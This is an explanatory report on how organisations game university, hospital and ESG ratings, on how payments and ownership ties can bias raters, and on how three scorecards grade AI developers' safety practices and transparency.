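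## How do rated organisations raise their scores without improving?

An organisation games a rating when it raises its score without getting better at what the rater wants to measure. It can send the rater false data, change which people are counted, move a problem to another organisation, or improve its documents without changing its conduct. Sending false data is the only plainly dishonest method and the easiest for a rater to detect.

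An organisation can work towards an indicator without gaming it. US News, which ranks universities as well as hospitals, gives credit for small classes, and a university that hires more teachers to get that credit has improved even if it cares only about its rank. But US News counts the share of classes with fewer than 20 students, so a university could also raise its score by moving two students out of every class of 21 and into lectures that already have more than 50. Hardly any student would learn more. One way to detect gaming is to look for a side effect that only gaming would produce, as Holmgren and Bates did when they checked prescribing software for needless warnings.

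### False data

Moshe Porat was dean of the business school at Temple University in Philadelphia from 1996 to 2018. He, a professor and another employee sent US News false figures about the school's online and part-time MBA programmes, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Former Temple Business School Dean Sentenced to Over One Year in Prison*). The figures concerned how many students had taken the GMAT (a standard admission test), how much work experience the part-time students had, and what share of students were part-time. US News ranked the online programme first in the country every year from 2015 to 2018. The part-time programme rose from 53rd in 2014 to 7th in 2017.

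The school advertised these ranks heavily. Enrolment in the online programme rose from 133 to 336, according to Midpage's summary of *United States v. Moshe Porat* (2023). The government estimated that the extra students in both programmes paid nearly $40 million in tuition.

In 2018 the school's administrators told US News that the GMAT data were false, and its rankings and enrolment then fell, according to Justia's *United States v. Porat* (2023). A jury convicted Porat of fraud in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and fined him $250,000. The case ended in June 2025, when the Supreme Court declined to review it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Supreme Court won’t review the fraud conviction of former dean of Temple* (2025).

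Columbia University climbed from 18th in the US News ranking in 1988 to joint second in the 2022 edition, and Thaddeus, a mathematician there, wondered why. In *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia’s U.S. News Ranking* (2022), he compared what Columbia had told US News with what he could work out from other sources, and found discrepancies. The last row of the table comes from his executive summary.

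| Measure | Columbia's figure | Thaddeus's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Classes with under 20 students | 82.5% | 62.7% to 66.9% |
| Classes with 50 or more students | 8.9% | 10.6% to 12.4% |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 100% | at most 96% |
| Faculty who are full-time | 96.5% | 74.1% |
| Students per member of faculty | 6 | 8 to 11 |

Thaddeus compiled a spreadsheet of thousands of classes from the enrolment figures that Columbia publishes online for every course. US News counts only classes with at least one undergraduate, but the listings don't show which classes those are. He therefore calculated the share twice, first assuming that undergraduates took none of the graduate-level courses open to them and then assuming that they took all of them. The true figure had to lie between the two results.

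The figure for full-time faculty was even easier to check, because universities also report it to the US government. US News counts each part-time teacher as a third of a full-time one. Columbia told US News that it had 1,601 full-time and 173 part-time faculty outside medicine, which gives 1,601 ÷ (1,601 + 173/3) = 96.5%. It told the government that it had 1,583 full-time and 1,662 part-time, which gives 1,583 ÷ (1,583 + 1,662/3) = 74.1%, the lowest share among the top 100 universities.

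Columbia at first defended its rank (Byrne 2022, *Columbia Claims It Deserves Its No. 2 Rank*). Its provost then announced a review and said that Columbia would not submit data that year. US News removed Columbia from the ranking for a time, then placed it 18th in September 2022. By then Columbia had acknowledged that it "miscalculated" some of its data, according to The Harvard Crimson. It later withdrew from the ranking.

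The measures in the table make up only 13% of the US News score, so they may not account for the whole fall. Thaddeus also questioned Columbia's reported spending on teaching, arguing that it included much of the $1.2 billion a year that its medical centre spends on treating patients. Fortune's *Columbia University ranking scandal raises questions over sky-high value of Ivy League* (2022) reports that he also dismissed the new rank, telling Gothamist it would be "ridiculous" to conclude that Columbia was now worse than Cornell but better than Berkeley.

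The Temple case established intent, but no court has found that anyone at Columbia meant to deceive. Thaddeus points out that every discrepancy he found favoured Columbia. This looks suspicious, since careless mistakes should go in both directions, but it could also happen without anyone lying if staff double-checked figures only when they looked disappointingly low.

### Changing who is in the count

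A school can also raise its figures without reporting anything false. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed 137 administrators and faculty members to study how US News rankings had changed American law schools. They concluded that most law schools had adopted strategies to manipulate their rank, according to the ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says*.

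Schools can easily raise their selectivity scores by changing which admitted students are counted. *Rating the Rankings*, by Espeland and Sauder in *Contexts*, describes schools that did this by temporarily moving admitted students with low test scores into part-time or evening programmes. Suppose a law school admits 160 students who average 165 on the admission test and 40 who average 155. The average for all 200 is 163. If the school moves the 40 into its evening programme and the rater counts only full-time students, the average rises to 165, although the school has admitted the same people.

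Schools can do something similar with graduate employment. A graduate working in a beauty salon could once count as employed, just like one working at a law firm. US News and the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, have since tightened the rules, according to GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), an account of Espeland and Sauder's book. Sauder didn't think the tighter rules had worried the schools much. He called it "a continual game", in which US News improves a measure and people find a way around it.

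Some schools encouraged or even required faculty to take leave in spring rather than autumn, because student-faculty ratios are based on autumn numbers. One college offered new graduates a $5 sandwich voucher for a $1 donation, to raise the share of alumni who gave. Espeland and Sauder note that such tactics are a subject of gossip and occasional exposés, so these stories are better evidence that the tactics exist than of how common they are.

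Espeland and Sauder call it reactivity when people change what they do because someone is measuring them. The term covers more than gaming. Career staff told them that they now spent much more time finding out whether every graduate had a job, and less time advising students or contacting employers. That makes the employment figure more accurate, but it may leave the graduates worse off. Staff also felt torn over whether to tell a student to wait for a better job or to accept the first offer so that they would be counted as employed in time.

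Rated organisations also change their spending in response to ratings. Law schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high test scores. They also spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on brochures for people at other schools who might fill in the US News reputation survey, though one dean said he threw these brochures straight into the recycling.

Schools manipulate their figures even when they think the measure is poor, because a lower rank can make a school worse. A tenth of a point on one measure may be enough to change a school's rank. If applicants and employers treat the change as real, a school that slips may attract weaker students the following year, and its next rank will be lower because of them. A dean who expects this can see manipulation as self-defence. However, Espeland and Sauder had no comparable group of unranked law schools, so their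 interviews can't show how much of the change in scholarships or staff time was due to the rankings.

### Moving the problem elsewhere

A company can improve its environmental score by selling its dirtiest plant. In *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) examined 888 sales of polluting industrial plants in the United States from 2000 to 2020. They could follow each plant after its sale because US law requires many industrial sites, whoever owns them, to report their toxic chemical releases each year.

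The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare plants that companies sold with plants they kept. Pollution and efforts to reduce it changed by about the same amount at both. Pollution didn't fall at the buyers' and sellers' other plants either, so there was no sign that sellers had sold the plants they couldn't clean up and concentrated on the rest, or that buyers had cut pollution at their existing plants to make room for the new one. The sold plants closed no sooner than similar plants that had never changed hands, so the sellers don't seem to have been getting rid of obsolete sites.

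The sellers' scores improved anyway. In the working-paper version, Duchin and colleagues estimate that a seller's overall ESG score rose by about half a point relative to companies that hadn't sold a polluting plant. That is 22% of a standard deviation, and environmental scores rose by 27% of one. Their 2025 summary puts the same gains at 103% and 160%, probably because it measures them against the average score, which is close to zero (0.32 in the working paper). Companies that sold non-polluting plants gained nothing, which suggests that raters were responding to the lower pollution and not to the sale itself.

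Several other findings suggest that the sellers were responding to public pressure. An environmental scandal nearly doubled a company's chance of selling a polluting plant but had no such effect on sales of clean ones. When pressure on companies rose by one standard deviation, sales of polluting plants became 54% more likely, while closures and efforts to cut pollution became only 9% to 31% more likely. Buyers were more likely to be private companies and less likely to have an ESG rating. Many were already suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners of the seller, so the seller could keep using the plant's output. After a sale, managers were about 12 percentage points more likely to mention environmental improvements when presenting results to investors.

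Duchin and colleagues consider all this consistent with greenwashing, in which companies make themselves look greener than they are. The higher score is correct as a measure of financial risk, because the sellers did face fewer enforcement actions afterwards, but wrong as a measure of harm, because the same pollution continues under new owners.

Companies appear to do the same with greenhouse gases. Berg, Ma and Streitz, in *Out of sight, out of mind*, estimate that sales of polluting assets after the 2015 Paris climate agreement moved 369 million tonnes of emissions, mostly out of large European companies under investor pressure and into companies that attract less attention. They find no evidence that the sellers did more to cut emissions in other ways.

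Selling polluting plants could still help eventually. If fewer companies want to own them, prices should fall, and companies may then build fewer. Duchin and colleagues found no sign of this, but they accept that it could take longer to appear than the period their data cover.

### Improving the documents

Many ESG indicators concern what a company has written down, such as a water-use policy or an emissions target. Writing a policy costs little, and the cost is a smaller share of revenue for a large company than for a small one. A reporting team that costs $300,000 a year would take 1% of revenue at a company with sales of $30 million, but 0.003% at one with sales of $10 billion. If scores partly reflect paperwork, large companies should score higher.

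*Size bias in refinitiv ESG data*, by Dobrick, Klein and Zwergel, found that larger companies, measured by staff, assets, market value and revenue, got better scores from Refinitiv, even though Refinitiv said it had minimised this bias. The bias has grown since 2019, according to the asset manager Mirova's summary of the research, *Size Bias in Refinitiv Datasets*.

Large companies' higher scores don't prove that they are gaming the ratings. A large company can also afford better filters and more safety inspectors, so it may deserve a higher score. *The influence of firm size on ESG score controlling for ratings agency* (2022) found that larger companies scored higher with every rater studied, but the strength of the link varied, and it was not statistically significant for many combinations of rater and industry.

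Cornaggia and Cornaggia found that companies reported improvements after a rater changed its criteria, without making any real changes. Many large companies also get high environmental scores without cutting their pollution or their emissions per unit of revenue, according to the Kleinman Center's *Mitigating Climate Change Through Green Investments*, but this is weaker evidence of gaming because it doesn't show companies reacting to the rater. Hospitals' near-perfect accounts of their own safety practices may be another example of gaming.

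A new policy can also be the first step towards real change. In a 2026 paper, Bams and van der Kroft separate what 9,130 companies aspired to from what they achieved. They conclude that when investors favour companies that are becoming more sustainable, those companies can raise money more cheaply, invest more in sustainability, and do better in the long run. They had earlier concluded that investors who follow ESG ratings make matters worse. A rater could give a company credit for a new policy for two or three years, then withdraw the credit unless results have improved.

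### What can a rater do without legal powers?

A rater without legal powers has fewer defences against gaming than a government, which can send inspectors and fine organisations that lie to them. The rater has to rely on organisations' permission, public information and publicity.

| Defence | Most useful against | Does the organisation have to agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing figures with public records | False data | No |
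| Full audit | False data | Yes |
| Direct testing | Good documents, poor conduct | Often |
| Unannounced changes of indicators | Changes to who is in the count | No |
| Penalties for false reports | False data | Not if the penalty is a lost rank |

Raters can audit the data they receive by comparing it with public records. This takes little work, and US News could have done it long before Thaddeus did. The gap between the full-time faculty figure Columbia gave US News and the one in public records was the largest of any top-100 university, so the comparison would have singled Columbia out. Raters can also question implausible answers, such as Columbia's claim to have a higher share of small classes than any other top-100 university. The median share for all national universities was 47.9%.

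A full audit requires access to an organisation's records. A rater can make this a condition of taking part, but some organisations will then decline, and the rater has to decide how to treat them. A less demanding condition is that organisations publish whatever they submit, so that their own staff can check it. Almost all of Columbia's competitors published a standard set of data, but Columbia didn't. Thaddeus points out that its rivals put themselves at a disadvantage by admitting that some of their faculty had no doctorate. An audit can only confirm that a figure is accurate, so it would have found nothing wrong with a law school that really had moved its weaker students to evening classes.

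Leapfrog's direct test of prescribing software is much harder for a hospital to satisfy with paperwork than a question about whether it has a safety policy, but hospitals have to agree to take the test. Raters need no permission to test something that anyone can buy, such as a car or a publicly available AI model. Raters can also survey people outside management. A university that misreports its class sizes, for example, would struggle to influence what a random sample of its students say about theirs.

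A rater can change its indicators at any time without announcing it, but secrecy has drawbacks. US News doesn't disclose how much weight it gives to each range of class sizes, perhaps to discourage gaming. That offers little protection, because anyone can guess that smaller classes score better. Secrecy also makes a rating harder to check, and an organisation can't work towards a goal it doesn't know about. The Florida judge's criticism of Leapfrog for burying its method in a footnote suggests that secrecy could be legally risky too.

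A rater would do better to announce what it will measure but not when. If US News waited until the year had ended and then picked a random date from it for counting faculty, schools would gain nothing from sending professors on leave in spring. US News would still have to rely on the schools' own records for that date.

An organisation profits from lying if the gain is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery. If a school would gain $40 million from false data and the chance of discovery were one in four, the penalty would have to exceed $160 million (40 ÷ 0.25) to make lying unprofitable. A rater that no law requires can't impose a fine of that size, but it can withdraw the school's rank, announce why, and refuse to rank the school again for several years. This could be expensive for a school that relies on its rank to attract students, but it may also discourage staff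 from admitting mistakes the way Temple's administrators did. A rater could reduce that problem by being more lenient with schools that correct their own data.

Criminal law is a stronger threat, but only in some cases. Porat argued that fraud law didn't cover him because he had lied to US News, while the people who lost money were students. The appeals court disagreed, according to The National Law Review's *“Convergence” Element of Wire Fraud On Thin Ice* (2023). His lawyers also objected that the students had received the education they paid for. The ruling should worry any dean who uses false data to attract fee-paying students. It is less of a threat to a hospital that exaggerates how well its staff communicate, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the claim was false, let alone that it was meant to obtain money.

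None of these defences would stop a company from raising its score by selling its dirtiest plant, because the sale is real and every figure may be accurate. Duchin and colleagues recommend that raters also count the pollution of a company's suppliers and partners. This would cover many of the sales they studied, but not a sale to a buyer with no other ties to the seller. A rater could cover those by continuing to count the plant's pollution against the seller for a few years after the sale. Where the law requires the plant to report its pollution, the rater could do this without the company's help.

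Espeland and Sauder suggest reducing the reward for gaming instead. If several rankings competed, or readers could choose their own weights, no single number would matter as much. They point out that business schools, which half a dozen media outlets rank, have more freedom than law schools, where US News dominates. But the dean of Temple's business school still lied to improve its position in one US News ranking.

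## Who pays the rater, and does the money affect the rating?

Many hospital raters earn money from the hospitals they rate, mainly by charging for the right to advertise a good result. The largest ESG raters sell mostly to investors, though some belong to groups that sell other services to the rated companies. Two studies of ESG ratings found higher scores for companies with a commercial or ownership tie to the rater. Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of hospital awards.

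### What raters sell, and to whom

A rater could charge its readers, as Consumer Reports does. But a grade behind a paywall embarrasses an organisation much less than one anyone can look up, so a rater that wants to apply pressure has good reason to publish for free and find the money elsewhere.

| Rater | What rated organisations can buy | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|
| US News | Badge licences, detailed data, advertising, "Featured Hospital" placement | Other advertisers |
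| Leapfrog | Badge licences, benchmarking, consulting | Employers, insurers and other data users |
| Healthgrades | Badge licences, marketing | Other advertisers |
| CDP | Membership and support, besides a fee for answering | Investors, large buyers, consultancies, grant-makers |
| MSCI | Nothing that affects the rating, by its own account | Investors |

A badge licence lets an organisation use a rater's award or logo in advertising for a fee. Children's Mercy, a hospital in Kansas City, paid US News $42,000 a year for one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospitals pay to use U.S. News 'Best Hospitals' logo*. Few other prices are public. A spokeswoman for the University of Kansas Hospital said its contract with US News barred it from disclosing the fee, Healthcare Dive reports. She also said the hospital paid nothing to be ranked.

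Badges made up 15% of US News's revenue in 2013, according to a Washington Post report cited by San Francisco's city attorney, Chiu (2023), in *Concerns with U.S. News & World Report Hospital Rankings*. The 15% covers all its "best of" lists, not just hospitals. Another 20% came from people searching for rankings online. US News therefore seems to have earned at least as much from readers' attention as from badges, though these figures are more than a decade old.

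Leapfrog's licences cost between $6,700 and $29,900 a year and brought in more than $4 million in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Florida attorney general's complaint, as reported by FOX 13. At those prices, $4 million would pay for about 130 to 600 licences. The complaint also alleges that Binder's bonus depended partly on revenue. No court has tested these claims.

Leapfrog also offers hospitals benchmarking tools and consulting, as the judge in the Tenet case noted (WUSF, 2026). The Leapfrog Group stresses that hospitals pay nothing to complete its survey or receive a grade, which is a fair reply to anyone who thinks it sells grades. But hospitals that answer the survey give Leapfrog free data that it sells.

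Healthgrades charges hospitals that want to advertise its awards, but no court or official inquiry appears to have published its prices.

CDP charges many of the companies that answer its questionnaire an administrative fee, and it can give an F to those that decline. CDP also sells memberships that include help with the answers. It accredits consultancies and software firms, which pay to be its partners and sell their own help to the same companies.

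Investors pay for most ESG ratings, through subscriptions to scores and the data behind them, whereas borrowers usually pay for credit ratings. But some ESG raters have sister businesses that deal with the rated companies, which makes this distinction less clear. ISS, for example, rates companies for investors, while a separate arm advises companies on governance and sustainability.

### What each payment encourages

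A rater that sells badges earns more when more organisations win. Suppose it charges $20,000 for a licence and a third of the 900 hospitals with an A buy one, giving it an income of $6 million. If it lowers the cut-off so that another 100 hospitals get an A, and a third of those also buy licences, it gains about $670,000, more than the shortfall Florida says Leapfrog was facing.

However, a more common award is worth less to each winner. In this example, the rater would lose money overall if the price of a licence fell by more than 10%. The rater can largely avoid this by adding categories instead, because a new award for stroke care doesn't obviously devalue the old one for cancer. This may partly explain why there are so many hospital awards, but patients also have good reasons to want separate ratings for separate conditions.

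Renewals give a rater a reason to favour particular clients. A hospital that loses its award has nothing to advertise and will probably stop paying, so the rater loses more money by downgrading a current customer than by downgrading a hospital that never bought a badge.

Selling data can tempt a rater to punish organisations that don't take part, as the judge in the Tenet case thought Leapfrog had done. Selling advice on raising scores creates a different temptation, because the rater has less reason to keep its method simple and would look foolish if clients followed the advice and their scores stayed the same.

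One drawback of relying on readers is that the publisher benefits from changes in rank even when the organisations haven't changed much, because few people would return to a league table that never changed. US News has often revised its method, but its revisions have mostly replaced opinion with patient outcomes, and it would be unfair to assume it made them to attract readers.

Charging investors avoids only some of these problems. Investors own shares in the rated companies and may not welcome a downgrade, which may be one reason MSCI seems to hold some back. Nonprofits funded by grants, including some that grade AI developers, don't need to please the organisations they rate, but they may choose topics that matter to their donors.

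None of this shows that money has changed a rating. A rater may resist the temptation because its staff are honest, or because its ratings would be worthless if readers stopped trusting them.

Comparing customers with everyone else doesn't settle whether money affects ratings either. Hospitals buy badges because they have won awards, so badge buyers would have better ratings even if the rater were fair. The Tenet hospitals claimed that Leapfrog's highest-rated hospitals tend to be its members, according to WUSF's *South Florida hospitals, Leapfrog Group seek court ruling over safety grades*. Leapfrog disputes this and denies running a "pay-for-play structure". Even if the hospitals were right, the reason might be that safer hospitals are keener to join. Better evidence would come from comparing ratings before and after an organisation formed a financial tie with the rater for reasons unrelated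 to its performance.

### When credit raters bought ESG raters

Such a tie arose around 2019, when the two largest credit raters bought ESG businesses. Moody's bought Vigeo Eiris, and S&P bought RobecoSAM's ESG ratings business. Both buyers already charged companies for credit ratings. The purchases therefore gave ESG raters that had no particular reason to please these companies a parent with a financial reason to do so.

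*Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (Li, Lou and Zhang, 2024) compared the parents' existing credit-rating clients with other companies before and after the purchases. The study used more than 25,000 ESG ratings, according to Singapore Management University's *Uncovering Biases in ESG Ratings*.

The researchers used a stacked difference-in-differences method. Because the two purchases happened at different times, they made a separate before-and-after comparison for each and then combined the results. Mirova's *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* explains that they also compared the two raters' scores with the consensus of Refinitiv, MSCI and Sustainalytics. If clients really had become more sustainable, those three raters' scores should have risen too.

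The table uses invented scores to show how this works.

| | Change in the purchased rater's score | Change in the other raters' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-rating clients | +6 | +2 | +4 |
| Other companies | +3 | +2 | +1 |

The purchased rater became more generous to everyone, but by 3 points more to clients, and that difference is the estimated effect of the tie.

Li and colleagues found that the purchased ESG raters gave higher ratings to their new parents' existing clients, especially those that did more business with the parent. Li and colleagues also found that the inflated ratings helped clients issue more green bonds, whose proceeds are meant for environmental projects, and helped the parents keep their credit-rating business.

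The higher scores are hard to explain without bias, because the inflated ratings predicted later ESG news about the companies less well. Credit analysts talk to their clients' managers and see information that outsiders don't, so the ESG analysts may have learned good things about these companies from their new colleagues. If that explained the higher scores, the ratings should have become better at predicting the news.

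The purchased raters may instead have changed their methods under new owners, in ways that happened to suit companies that borrow a lot. The comparison with other raters is also imperfect, because raters disagree so much and because MSCI seems to take account of its rivals' scores. If MSCI raised its own scores in response to the inflated ratings, the study would have understated the bias. But the effect was larger for bigger clients, and the ratings became poorer predictors. Both findings point to the commercial tie, and a change of method would have to explain both.

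The companies were paying another part of the rater's group for something other than their ESG ratings, and that link still affected the scores. A rater is therefore not necessarily independent just because the organisations it rates pay nothing to be rated.

### When the rater and the company share an owner

A rater may also favour a company that pays it nothing. *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* (Tang, Yan and Yao, 2025) studied "sister firms", companies that share a major shareholder with the rater. Such overlaps are easy to find because several raters belong to listed groups, and large fund managers own shares in most listed companies.

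Sister firms tended to get higher ESG ratings. As with badge buyers, a simple comparison can't show why, since a shareholder might prefer both well-run companies and well-run raters. The stronger test used changes in the rater's ownership that turned companies into sister firms. The rater later raised those companies' ratings, while other raters left theirs unchanged. If the companies had suddenly improved, the other raters should have raised their ratings too.

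*The Determinants of ESG Ratings* attributes part of the difference to information. A common owner knows the company well and can pass on favourable facts that have little bearing on its business, which can raise the rating even if nobody at the rater intends to do a favour. For example, if a mining company has planted trees at its head office, other raters may not hear about it or may ignore it, but an analyst who learns of it from a shareholder might give the company some credit.

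The researchers found little evidence that ratings rose because the common owner pressed the company to improve, since the owner's shareholder proposals on ESG topics weren't associated with higher ratings. The effect was larger when the owner held a bigger stake in the rater, and sister firms that started with high ratings often performed worse on ESG matters afterwards. Both results fit favouritism better than genuine improvement.

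Both studies measure average differences across many companies, so neither can show that a particular rating is biased. They also concern raters whose analysts have to make many judgements, which leaves more room for favouritism than applying a fixed formula to public data.

### Why nobody has tested hospital badges

The nearest equivalent for hospitals would be a study of whether hospitals' ratings improve after they buy a badge, compared with the ratings of similar hospitals that don't buy one. Researchers could also check whether hospitals that bought a badge last year land just above a cut-off more often than their underlying data would predict, as would be expected if the rater favours its customers.

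Researchers would need to know which hospitals paid, and raters don't publish that. They could try to identify customers from billboards and websites, but they would miss payments for data and advertising because those payments aren't public.

US News scores hospitals in most of its specialties with a published formula and mostly public data, so it would struggle to favour one client unnoticed. But a rater with a published formula can still favour its clients as a group, by setting a generous cut-off or adding a category that most of them will win, then applying the new rule equally to everyone. To detect this, researchers would have to study why the rules changed as well as whether the rater followed them.

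### San Francisco's inquiry into US News

In a letter of 20 June 2023, David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, asked US News for a list of the hospitals that had paid it and told it to disclose the payments prominently. He relied on guidance from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, under which anyone who endorses a product should reveal any connection to the seller that people wouldn't expect and that might affect how much they trust the endorsement.

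The argument depends on whether a ranking is an endorsement. US News stated in a disclaimer on its website that it did not endorse information found there. Chiu called this "perplexing" from a company that urges patients to rely on its "Best Hospitals" lists. He has a point, since few readers would see much difference between calling a hospital one of the best and recommending it. But newspapers have long reviewed restaurants and cars while selling advertising to the same industries, and readers may expect US News to do something similar.

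Chiu also questioned the rankings themselves, using a California law that lets city attorneys demand evidence for factual claims in advertising. For example, US News's ranking of children's hospitals gave 19 points for care of cystic fibrosis and one for care of sickle cell disease. Sickle cell disease affects about 1 in 365 Black Americans, while cystic fibrosis affects about 1 in 3,500 white Americans and far fewer Black ones. He was also concerned that US News appeared to own part of Doximity, the online network through which it surveyed doctors. That stake would give US News a reason to keep using the network, though not to favour any particular hospital.

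US News replied in July that the letter infringed its freedom of expression. In January 2024 Chiu issued two subpoenas, asking, among other things, how much each hospital had paid for badges, data, advertising and "Featured Hospital" placement. US News sued him in federal court the day before its answers were due. It maintained that it gave "no weight to financial considerations" in its rankings.

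The court dismissed the suit on 7 May 2024 without deciding whether the subpoenas violated free speech. *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss and Anti-SLAPP Motion to Strike* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) explains that US News had sued too early. Chiu couldn't enforce the subpoenas himself and would have had to ask a state court, where US News could have raised all its objections before it had to hand anything over.

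The judge also granted Chiu's motion under California's anti-SLAPP law, which is meant to stop people from using weak lawsuits to silence others, so US News had to pay the city attorney's legal fees, according to *U.S. News & World Report v. Chiu* by FIRE, a free-speech group. FIRE backed US News's appeal on this point, and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2024) and other media organisations filed a brief in its support. They had reason to worry even if they thought US News should disclose its income, since an official who can demand a publisher's contracts because he doubts its rankings could use the same power against reporting he dislikes.

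The two sides settled on 25 April 2025. US News agreed to state on its Best Hospitals home page and its lists of ranked hospitals that it may earn revenue from some hospitals, with a link to a page describing how. It also agreed to publish an article by Chiu about his concerns, and did so that August. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney reaches settlement with U.S. News & World Report* (2025) presents the settlement as a win for transparency.

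The announced terms were modest. Readers can now learn that some hospitals pay US News, but a patient choosing between two hospitals still can't tell whether either one does. Chiu had first asked for the hospitals' names, but the terms don't require US News to publish them or to change its method. No court found that payments had affected a ranking, and researchers still lack the customer list they would need to check for an effect.

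### New rules for ESG raters

The European Union has gone further with ESG raters. Its ESG Ratings Regulation (2024/3005), which has applied since 2 July 2026, requires firms that offer ESG ratings in the EU to get permission from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), with separate routes for firms based elsewhere. The regulation doesn't require any company to have a rating. ESMA can fine a rater up to 10% of its annual turnover.

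Under the regulation, a company that issues ESG ratings can't also offer consulting, credit ratings or audits. It can do some other business, such as banking and insurance, if it keeps that work separate and controls the conflicts of interest. If a rater also produces benchmarks, the indices that many funds follow, ESMA decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

These limits apply to individual legal entities, not whole corporate groups, so a group can still own a credit rater and an ESG rater if they are separate companies. Li and colleagues found bias in ratings issued by a business that another part of its corporate group had reason to influence. Legal separation alone probably wouldn't have prevented that bias. The regulation also requires raters to identify, manage and disclose conflicts of interest, and ESMA can demand action over conflicts that arise from a rater's ownership.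 Whether these rules reduce the bias will depend heavily on how ESMA enforces them.

Raters must also publish more about their methods, including whether a rating measures financial risks to the company, the company's effects on the world, or both. This should help investors who mistake a financial risk score for a measure of harm. Raters that combine environmental, social and governance scores must disclose the weight of each. The regulation doesn't let ESMA dictate the method, so raters can still disagree.

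It is too early to know what difference the rules have made, because existing raters had four months from July 2026 to apply for permission. In a few years, researchers could repeat Li and colleagues' comparison to see whether clients still get higher scores.

The UK is moving more slowly. In 2025 the government legislated to bring ESG raters under the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms. That December, the authority proposed rules on transparency, governance and conflicts of interest. It planned to publish the final rules in late 2026, and they are due to take effect in June 2028. Neither the EU's rules nor the UK's cover hospital rankings, whose publishers can still sell badges to the hospitals they rank.

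## What do scorecards of AI developers measure, and how far do they agree?

Nonprofits and academics now publish scorecards of AI developers. The Future of Life Institute grades developers' general safety practices, SaferAI rates their written safety frameworks, and a Stanford-led group of academics scores how much they disclose. All three scorecards rank Anthropic first and xAI last among the five developers they have in common. They disagree about some of the others, mostly because they measure different things. A high grade on any of them cannot show that a developer's models are safe, because the raters rely heavily on what developers choose to publish.

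### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. It came out in July 2026 and is the latest of four editions. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, test results and a 35-question survey sent to the companies. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then used this evidence to give letter grades.

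The experts graded whole domains, not single indicators, and each graded only the domains in their own field. The institute set no weights within a domain, so one expert could give the most weight to outside testing and another to how thoroughly a company tests its own models. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades with equal weight. The table shows Anthropic's grades and their points on the US university scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

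| Domain | Indicators | One example | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Outside experts test models before release | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks | B− | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Thresholds that trigger a response | B− | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | 4 | A strategy for controlling future systems | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | The quality of the whistleblowing policy | B | 3.0 |
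| Information sharing | 10 | Publishing the standing instructions given to a chatbot | B+ | 3.3 |

The points add up to 15.3, and 15.3 ÷ 6 = 2.55. The published score is 2.66, a C+. The two differ because the letter grades leave out fractions of a point, and the institute seems to round down. For example, OpenAI's 2.28 earns a C (2.0), though it is much closer to a C+ (2.3). Adding up the letter grades gives too low a total for all nine companies.

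Without the existential-safety domain, Anthropic would average (15.3 − 1.3) ÷ 5 = 2.80, a B−. Starting from the published 2.66 gives a slightly higher figure but the same letter. The order of the companies would barely change, because all nine got a D+ or worse in this domain. Only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese developers with overall scores of 0.88 and 0.87, could swap places. A reader who thinks the fear of losing control of AI is exaggerated can therefore ignore the domain and keep almost the same ranking, though scores across the industry would be somewhat higher.

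The institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover existential safety. It included the domain because prominent AI researchers have called for planning ahead for extreme risks.

The choice of indicators also affects the overall grade, even without fixed weights. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. If reviewers weighted the indicators in each domain equally, whistleblowing would make up 12.5% of the overall grade (3 ÷ 4 ÷ 6) and the four safety benchmarks would make up 7.4% (4 ÷ 9 ÷ 6). Whistleblowing matters a good deal in an industry that outsiders can't inspect, but few readers would guess that it could count for more than tests of the models themselves.

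Small differences in letter grades deserve little attention. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI got a C+ with a score of 2.31, and a fall of 0.03 lowered its grade to a C. The 2026 report lists this grade as a C in the table but a C+ in the text.

### Two narrower scorecards

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, rates only what a developer has promised in its safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most harm it is willing to risk, for example as a number of deaths. The researchers scored each criterion from 0% to 100% and weighted it by importance. A framework that says the company "may consider" a step scores lower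 than one that says the company will take it.

The overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing framework on each criterion would score only 51%. The scores are low partly because SaferAI compares a young industry with industries that have had decades to learn from accidents.

SaferAI gives equal weight to how companies identify risks, analyse them, treat them and govern the process. With these weights, Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. If SaferAI gave risk treatment double weight, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.6% to 21.0%. These scores are from 2025. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, and Anthropic has since replaced the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

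The third scorecard, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), measures openness. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each that a company satisfied. Foundation models are large AI models that can serve many purposes, such as those behind chatbots. The indicators cover the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and how people use it. Twelve of them are about how companies acquire training data, so that topic alone is worth 12% of the score.

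IBM scored 95, far above the average of 41. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. A high score means a company discloses a lot, not that it behaves well. For example, a developer can earn a point by revealing how much energy it used to train a model, regardless of the amount.

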